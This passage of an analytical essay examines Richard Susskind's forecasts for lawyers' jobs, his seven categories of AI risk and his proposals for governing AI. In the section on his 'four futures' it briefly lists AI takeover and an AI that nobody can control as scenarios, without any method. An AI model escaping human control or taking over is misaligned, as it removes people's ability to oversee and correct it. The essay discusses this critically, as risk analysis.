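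Neither gives numbers, so the size of the fall is unclear. Their agreement is still some evidence, because Vos has no thesis about the end of lawyers to defend.

The dispute over lawyers' jobs is about whether demand for their work will grow faster than their productivity. In the speech Hilborne reported, Lord Sales, the Supreme Court judge, said the number of lawyers needed for "the same quantity of legal work" may fall sharply. Abrahams expects the quantity of work to rise. If AI lets each lawyer do three times as much, demand for lawyers' work has to triple to keep their number steady.

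The extra County Court claims that Vos describes are some evidence of rising demand, but many of the claimants prepare their own cases. Their claims create work for lawyers mainly when the defendant hires one, as happened in the Garfield case. That work may not last if defendants start using AI too.

### What slows the change

Susskind himself has supplied some of the best evidence against a quick transformation. In 2008 he argued that firms should break legal work into tasks and send the routine ones to cheaper workers or to software. He returned to the idea in *Vertically Integrated Legal Service* (The Practice, 2021), written with Neville Eisenberg, a former managing partner of a London law firm. They concluded that "lawyers are needed for all legal jobs".

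They found that splitting up the work was much easier to talk about than to do, an admission Rose summed up in a headline as "harder than expected". Few firms knew how to divide a case among several suppliers and combine the results. Clients preferred to deal with one supplier because they worried that something would be missed between two. Even cheap, routine matters raised difficult legal questions, so someone with legal training had to watch for them.

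The article also gives evidence on the part of the 2017 forecast that covered 2016 to 2020. Susskind had expected this to be the period when firms found cheaper people to do the work. He was right about the direction of change but overestimated its scale. Many firms did set up low-cost centres, but he and Eisenberg call these "modest in scope". New kinds of legal supplier had just over 1.5 percent of a global market worth $850 billion to $900 billion, or about $13 billion.

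In 2021, Susskind thought that a human lawyer was "invariably needed in the loop", and in 2026 he expects that human involvement will make things worse by the early 2030s. These positions are compatible, since the 2021 article said that supervision was a job for lawyers "for now at least" and generative AI arrived in between. But the 2021 article does show that he had underestimated how much legal knowledge routine work requires, and he could be making the same mistake in his current forecast.

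Lawyers' own habits also slow change. Susskind told Axiom's audience that he and his son studied nine professions and found lawyers slower to adopt new technology than all the others except the clergy. Part of the reason is that a firm that charges by the hour loses income when it works faster, unless it changes its pricing. He and Eisenberg made this point about earlier technology, and in 2026 he said that many elite firms privately see AI as a way to raise profits within their existing structure.

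Surveys show that lawyers' adoption of AI is well under way but uneven. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters report cited by the Future Lawyer Blog, 41 percent of law-firm respondents used generative AI and 18 percent called it central to their workflow. Only 16 percent reported using AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with less supervision. Small firms and sole practitioners find it harder to pay for the tools and training. At large commercial firms, 15 percent of lawyers told LexisNexis UK that they depend completely on AI, according to LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis both sell AI to lawyers, so they have a reason to publicise high figures.

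These figures fit Susskind's forecast that AI will mainly make lawyers more efficient for a few years, since they mostly use it for research, document review and summaries. The figures are less relevant to his forecast for the 2030s, which depends on what clients do. If clients can use AI directly, lawyers gain no protection by adopting it slowly.

Clients have mixed feelings about that. Abrahams says Lawpath at first found little interest in a purely do-it-yourself service, and succeeded by combining software with advice from human lawyers. The Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulation in England and Wales, reported in June 2026 that members of its public panel were "deeply uncomfortable with the idea of autonomous tools". Yet Vos says nearly everyone already asks a chatbot first. People may be happy to get a free answer from a machine but still want a person to take responsibility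 for it when the stakes are high.

Institutions also affect how quickly professional work changes. In *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms*, Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues warn against predicting AI's effects from the technology alone, because those effects also depend on national rules and on how professions organise themselves. Susskind and Eisenberg noted in 2021, for example, that many countries do not let businesses other than law firms provide legal services. The same software could therefore displace lawyers in one country and only assist them in another.

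### What would count against him by 2035?

The 2035 forecast is hard to refute because it depends on AI advancing as fast as the companies expect. If it doesn't, Susskind can say he only described what would follow if they were right. The 2031 forecast is loose because it covers both a radical change in the lawyer's role and the end of that role. Vos, who thinks lawyers will be needed as much as ever, also expects "radical and fundamental" changes.

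His September 2026 prediction is a better test because it has no such condition and researchers can check it. If the best systems in 2033 still fail a large share of realistic research questions, or if careful lawyers still improve the systems' work, he will have been wrong about reliability.

The strongest evidence against Susskind's forecast for jobs would be clients still paying lawyers for most of what they pay for today, even though the systems are reliable and the law lets people use them. The useful figure is how much of the work that clients now bring to lawyers still reaches them in 2035. The number of lawyers would not settle the question, because Susskind told Garber that people would probably stop using the word "lawyer" and that there would be legal risk managers and legal knowledge engineers instead. The number of problems people solve with AI would not settle it either, because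 many of those people would never have hired a lawyer.

Vos largely agrees with Susskind about the machines but has in effect made the opposite forecast about lawyers. He expects machines to inform or direct routine judicial decisions within 15 to 20 years, and to be as reliable as human judges. But he thinks people will need other people to explain those decisions and help them accept the results, so lawyers will have at least as much to do. If by the mid-2030s AI is settling ordinary claims and law firms are recruiting as many trainees as they did before AI, Vos will have been right about the profession and Susskind wrong.

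## The risks he sees in AI and how he would govern it

The loss of professional jobs is only one of the harms Susskind thinks AI might do. In his 2025 book he sorts the dangers into seven categories, which he covers in about ten pages. Mlčáková lists them in this order:

- Existential risks could wipe out humanity or make social structures collapse. Lyu gives the example of an AI that nobody can control.
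- Catastrophic risks involve deaths, injuries or damage on a scale short of extinction, for instance if terrorists used AI as a weapon.
- Political risks concern power, democracy and freedom. Publishers Weekly picks out the possibility of "relentless surveillance".
- Socio-economic risks are problems that AI speeds up, such as unemployment and the gap between rich and poor. According to Gibb (2025), in *Controlling AI is the great challenge of our age*, Susskind expects driverless cars to have "colossal consequences" for 10 percent of the labour force.
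- Unreliability, in his account, is mainly about bias. A recruitment system that learned from a firm's past decisions might go on rejecting the kinds of people the firm used to reject.
- Dependence grows as people hand more over to AI. Gibb mentions E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people rely on a machine for everything and it breaks down.
- Inaction means failing to use AI. People who can't afford a lawyer would go without help that a machine could have given them.

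Lyu also counts seven risks but includes "psychological risks", such as confusion about identity, which Mlčáková does not list. Morrison gives the same list as Mlčáková.

Susskind includes inaction among the risks because he doesn't want to put people off AI. But reducing that risk can increase the risk of dependence. A hospital that avoids diagnostic systems will miss illnesses they would have caught, but one that uses them for everything may end up with doctors who can't cope when the systems fail.

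He would assess each risk by its likelihood, severity and timescale. Job losses look likely, serious and fairly close. Human extinction looks much less likely and is hard to date, but is as severe as anything could be. These measures help people see where they disagree, but to rank the risks, someone still has to decide how to weigh severity against likelihood, and that decision matters most for existential risk.

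### Does "unlikely" justify "high alert"?

Gibb, who reviewed the book for The Spectator, reports that Susskind thinks AI could destroy humanity, through weapons or by accident, but considers this unlikely. Susskind still wants people to be in a "high state of alert". He writes that dismissing talk of existential risk or catastrophe is "either disingenuous or plain daft".

Someone can consistently hold both views, but whether the first supports the second depends on how unlikely he means. Gibb reports no probability, and neither do Mlčáková, Morrison or Lyu. A one in a hundred chance of killing eight billion people is an average loss of 80 million lives, which is easily enough to justify a major effort by governments. A one in a million chance is an average loss of 8,000, fewer than die on the world's roads in three days. Both figures leave out the people who would never be born, who some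 philosophers think matter most. His call for high alert makes sense if he means something closer to one in a hundred, but he needs an argument for that probability.

Susskind's definition of existential risk makes the question harder to settle. Researchers in the field usually reserve the term for extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but he also counts the collapse of social structures, from which people might recover. Such a collapse is more likely than extinction but less bad, so the word "unlikely" doesn't describe both very well.

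He has a better argument based on timing. The Critic reports that he thinks the genie is half out of the bottle and will stay that way for only about another decade. If control gets harder as systems improve, people who wait until disaster looks likely will act too late. Staying alert also takes little effort, if it means watching and preparing. Stopping AI development would require a far greater sacrifice, and justifying it would take a numerical estimate of the risk, not just the word "unlikely".

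"Plain daft" goes too far, because Susskind accepts that the hype hypothesis has serious proponents, and someone who believes AI will soon stall has a reason to dismiss the threat from superintelligence. They have less reason to dismiss the threat from weapons, because a terrorist might do great harm with a system well short of superintelligence.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

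Many critics object to the effect of such warnings more than to their truth. A 2023 article in Noema argued that worrying about a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and researchers from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. The Critic's review of Susskind's book similarly concludes that "our AI problems are closer and much more human than we think", referring to states competing for power through AI.

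In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how the distraction can work. He says the case for doom sounds like science fiction, so many reasonable researchers he talks to also dismiss risks that are only a few years away or already here. One present harm he mentions is that students who rely on AI too much don't learn. He is reporting conversations, so it's hard to know how common the reaction is.

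Most of Susskind's seven categories of risk cover present harms, so it would be unfair to say he ignores them. Two of the three neglected risks he named at Axiom's London event in June 2026 were the loss of white-collar jobs and the damage that deepfakes and misinformation do to democracy. He expects the job losses to cause social unrest, particularly among graduates who can't find the work they trained for. Carlini's point still applies to him because it is about how an audience reacts. A reader who finds the chapters on extinction far-fetched may take the chapters on work less seriously too. That is a reason to present the risks separately, but it doesn't show that the risk of extinction is unreal.

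### The comparison with nuclear technology

The third risk Susskind named in June was the use of AI in weapons. He said nuclear technology is the closest analogy to AI, closer than the internet, smartphones or social media, because those earlier enabling technologies brought risks but not existential ones.

A former UK defence secretary makes a similar comparison in a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. He used to regard nuclear war as the most dangerous threat to humanity and now thinks superintelligent AI is a threat "analogous in scale". He wants governments to ban it.

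The nuclear analogy is reasonable about how bad things could get but less helpful about control. Building a bomb takes rare material, and governments have kept most of that work under their own control. Susskind told Marr that the data, chips and capability for AI, by contrast, belong to "a very small number of non-state-based organizations". Anyone who obtains a trained model's file can also copy it, which is not true of a warhead. The specialised chips used to train AI are the closest thing to enriched uranium, because few companies can make them and governments can restrict their sale. Another difference is that governments knew what they were trying to prevent after Hiroshima, and AI has had no comparable demonstration.

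### AI evolution and the four futures

Susskind's most speculative idea is the AI evolution hypothesis, which he takes from cosmologists such as Martin Rees. He told Marr that the universe is 13.8 billion years old, while humanity has existed for only a couple of hundred thousand years. Perhaps humanity's only contribution to the cosmos, he said, will be to create a much greater intelligence that spreads through the universe and replaces us.

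In the book he reaches a similar point through the history of communication. He borrows the scholar Walter Ong's ages of speech, writing and print, and thinks society is now moving from print into a fourth, digital age. The fifth might be transhumanism, in which technology changes human beings themselves, and in the sixth AI might replace them.

The comparison of ages makes humanity look small, but it isn't evidence that anything will replace us, and any successor would be even younger. It also doesn't show whether replacement would be good.

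Susskind sets out four possible futures in a chapter called "The great schism". Mlčáková describes them as follows:

1. AI takes over completely.
2. Humans merge with AI.
3. Humans and AI remain physically separate but share a community in which AI is dominant.
4. Humans shut AI down, which Susskind thinks is unworkable.

He then poses a choice between defending human primacy and accepting AI primacy. According to Gibb, he wants people to "shout loudly" for humanity's future and to act within the next decade through national and international law. Mlčáková reports that he ends by asking readers to support AI while protecting future human beings and what is wonderful about the Earth.

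This choice fits poorly with his four futures. If shutting AI down is impossible, the three that remain are takeover, merger and life under a dominant AI. None of them leaves separate human beings in charge of highly capable machines, so it is unclear what defending human primacy would achieve. The RUSI commentary suggests keeping AI but prohibiting superintelligence, an option missing from his four. That might also prove unworkable, because every country with the necessary chips would have to comply, but it is a different proposal from switching off all AI and has to be answered separately.

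Abbate's criticism is persuasive here. In a passage Naughton quotes, she says Susskind "leaves little room for human agency" and never urges readers to imagine anyone but giant companies controlling AI. He does say that the future depends on what people do in the next few years, but he gives them few futures to aim for.

### Could the machines be conscious?

Susskind leaves open whether machines could ever be conscious. He quotes the philosophers A. C. Grayling and Bryan Magee on how mysterious even human consciousness is. He doubts that comparing machine consciousness with human consciousness is useful, and proposes the word "quasi-consciousness" for whatever machines may have.

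His other "quasi-" words work where only the result matters to the client. Consciousness is different because the moral question is whether the machine feels anything, and outcome-thinking can't answer it. People have moral obligations to a machine that suffers, even if it shows no sign of suffering, but not to one that only behaves as if it suffers.

Whether machines can feel anything also affects the choice about primacy. If AI replaced humanity and felt nothing, the universe might contain great intelligence and nobody to enjoy it. Someone who thinks machines could have rich inner lives might mind the replacement less. Susskind's new word lets him discuss the machines without settling the question, but nobody can sensibly choose AI's primacy without an opinion on it.

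### How he would govern AI

Mlčáková finds four main proposals in the book. One is to bring in experts from many disciplines. Susskind's reason, as reported in Legal Talk Network's *Perplexed about AI?* (2025), is that technology is too important to leave only to technologists. He told Marr that technologists' experience of ethics, law-making and policy "is likely to be minimal", and called for an "army" of the best economists, sociologists, lawyers, business people and policymakers. In his foreword for the Society for Computers and Law, he says that lawyers should help develop the law of AI as well as advise on it.

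"This is our Apollo mission," Susskind told Marr. The comparison conveys the scale he wants, but Apollo had one goal, and everyone could tell when it was met. An economist who wants growth and a sociologist who wants secure communities may disagree about the goal of AI policy, and adding more experts won't resolve that disagreement.

Susskind recognises this problem in his next proposal, which is that people should decide what they want from AI before they look for the most effective way to get it. This is sensible, because a government that starts with rules for chatbots may never ask whether it wants children to learn from them at all. But he doesn't say who should decide when people want different things.

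The third is what-if-AGI thinking, which he applies to whole societies as well as to firms. Lyu lists the questions it raises, including what rules people would need, who would share in the wealth, what jobs would be left and how to protect people's dignity. Susskind told Marr that AI systems could create wealth while making "the old wealth creators" unnecessary. Governments could apply this thinking to their own budgets now, whether or not AGI arrives by 2035. Many rely heavily on taxing wages, so mass unemployment would reduce their income just as more people needed support.

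Susskind wants ethics, regulation and limits built into AI systems. He compares this to a solitaire app that does not allow illegal moves. He told Axiom's audience that companies could build compliance into their operating systems in the same way, so that staff could not take certain actions. AI agents could also search a company's data for early signs of trouble, such as a cartel or a wrongful dismissal.

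Built-in limits suit rules that a program can check exactly, such as a ban on payments above a certain amount, but they are much harder to apply to AI itself. A programmer wrote the solitaire app's rules by hand, whereas a modern AI model learns its behaviour from data. Developers can't insert "never help with a weapon" as a rule it must follow. They can train the model to refuse and put other controls around it, but either can fail. Susskind himself assumes that people don't fully understand how AI works, which makes his solitaire example less reassuring.

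### Faster laws and a new kind of legal person

Susskind also calls for processes that can produce laws and regulations "in weeks rather than years" (quoted in Botsford). He told Axiom that regulation today is slow and politically compromised, and that most of it is national although the problem is global.

But he warns against rushing to regulate. He thinks people use the word "regulation" too loosely, that rules can be too narrow or too broad, and that debate often considers only what is technically possible today. Cross blames process-thinking for part of this, because people who focus on how current systems work tend to write rules for those systems.

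The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. If computing power for training keeps growing at the rate Susskind expects, a threshold that once covered only a few models could soon cover many. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law.

That arrangement suggests a way to reconcile his two demands. A parliament can take its time over the aims of a law and let a regulator update the technical details within weeks. Making the whole law in weeks would be riskier, because AI companies would have experts ready to comment and most of the public would not.

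Susskind's most unusual legal proposal is a new form of legal personality for AI. A legal person can hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued. Companies are already legal persons, so an AI would not need to be conscious to become one. He compares future systems to "high-performing aliens" and says existing legal categories won't suit them. A new category could let the law give AI systems suitable entitlements, duties and permissions.

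The main danger of making AI systems legally responsible for their own mistakes is that companies would use this to escape blame. If an AI adviser owned nothing, a client who won a case against it would collect nothing. The law could require such systems to carry insurance, which would help the client but might still leave the developer with less reason to be careful. Pasquale's proposal to trace every system to a creator, controller and owner avoids this problem. It works less well for a system that has changed a great deal since it was built, and Susskind's new category might be useful in such cases.

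Gibb observes that Susskind "refrains from offering concrete answers", for example on where to draw the line in the dispute over AI and copyright, or what to do about drivers who lose their jobs to driverless cars. She is largely right. He says that intellectual property law must be completely "reconceptualised", but that doesn't settle whether an AI company may train on a novelist's books. His best defence is that he wrote a short guide to thinking about AI and wants people from many fields to work out the answers, though this defence is weaker because he also says that humanity has about ten years.

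### His post at the Commonwealth

Susskind's one official role in this area dates from 1 July 2024, when Patricia Scotland, then Secretary-General of the Commonwealth, made him her Special Envoy for Justice and Artificial Intelligence. His job was to help the 56 member countries use AI to meet the United Nations goal of equal access to justice by 2030, according to The Commonwealth's *Commonwealth Secretary-General appoints Prof Richard Susskind Special Envoy for Justice and AI* (2024).

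The remit of Susskind's Commonwealth post was about the benefits of AI, and so about the risk he calls inaction. But he had a wider purpose, and told Axiom's audience that he took the post because the Commonwealth has 2.6 billion people and might be able to exert coordinated international influence.

The appointment seems to have ended. The announcement gave no term, and his OECD biography for a 2025 event still listed him as envoy, but Axiom described the role in the past tense in June 2026. Scotland has also left office, and Shirley Botchwey has succeeded her (The Commonwealth, *Commonwealth Secretary-General Shirley Botchwey marks one year in office*).

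### Are governments "sleepwalking"?

At the same event Susskind said that governments were not preparing for AGI and that we are "sleepwalking". That is too harsh about AI safety. In November 2023 governments including those of the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that the most advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to study the safety of such systems, and in 2024 the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature. However, the declaration contains no enforceable rules, and the treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. The EU's AI Act is binding, but like the other measures it is mainly about making AI safe and protecting people's rights. Susskind's charge is fair on the question of how people would earn a living after AGI, which none of these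 measures does much to address.
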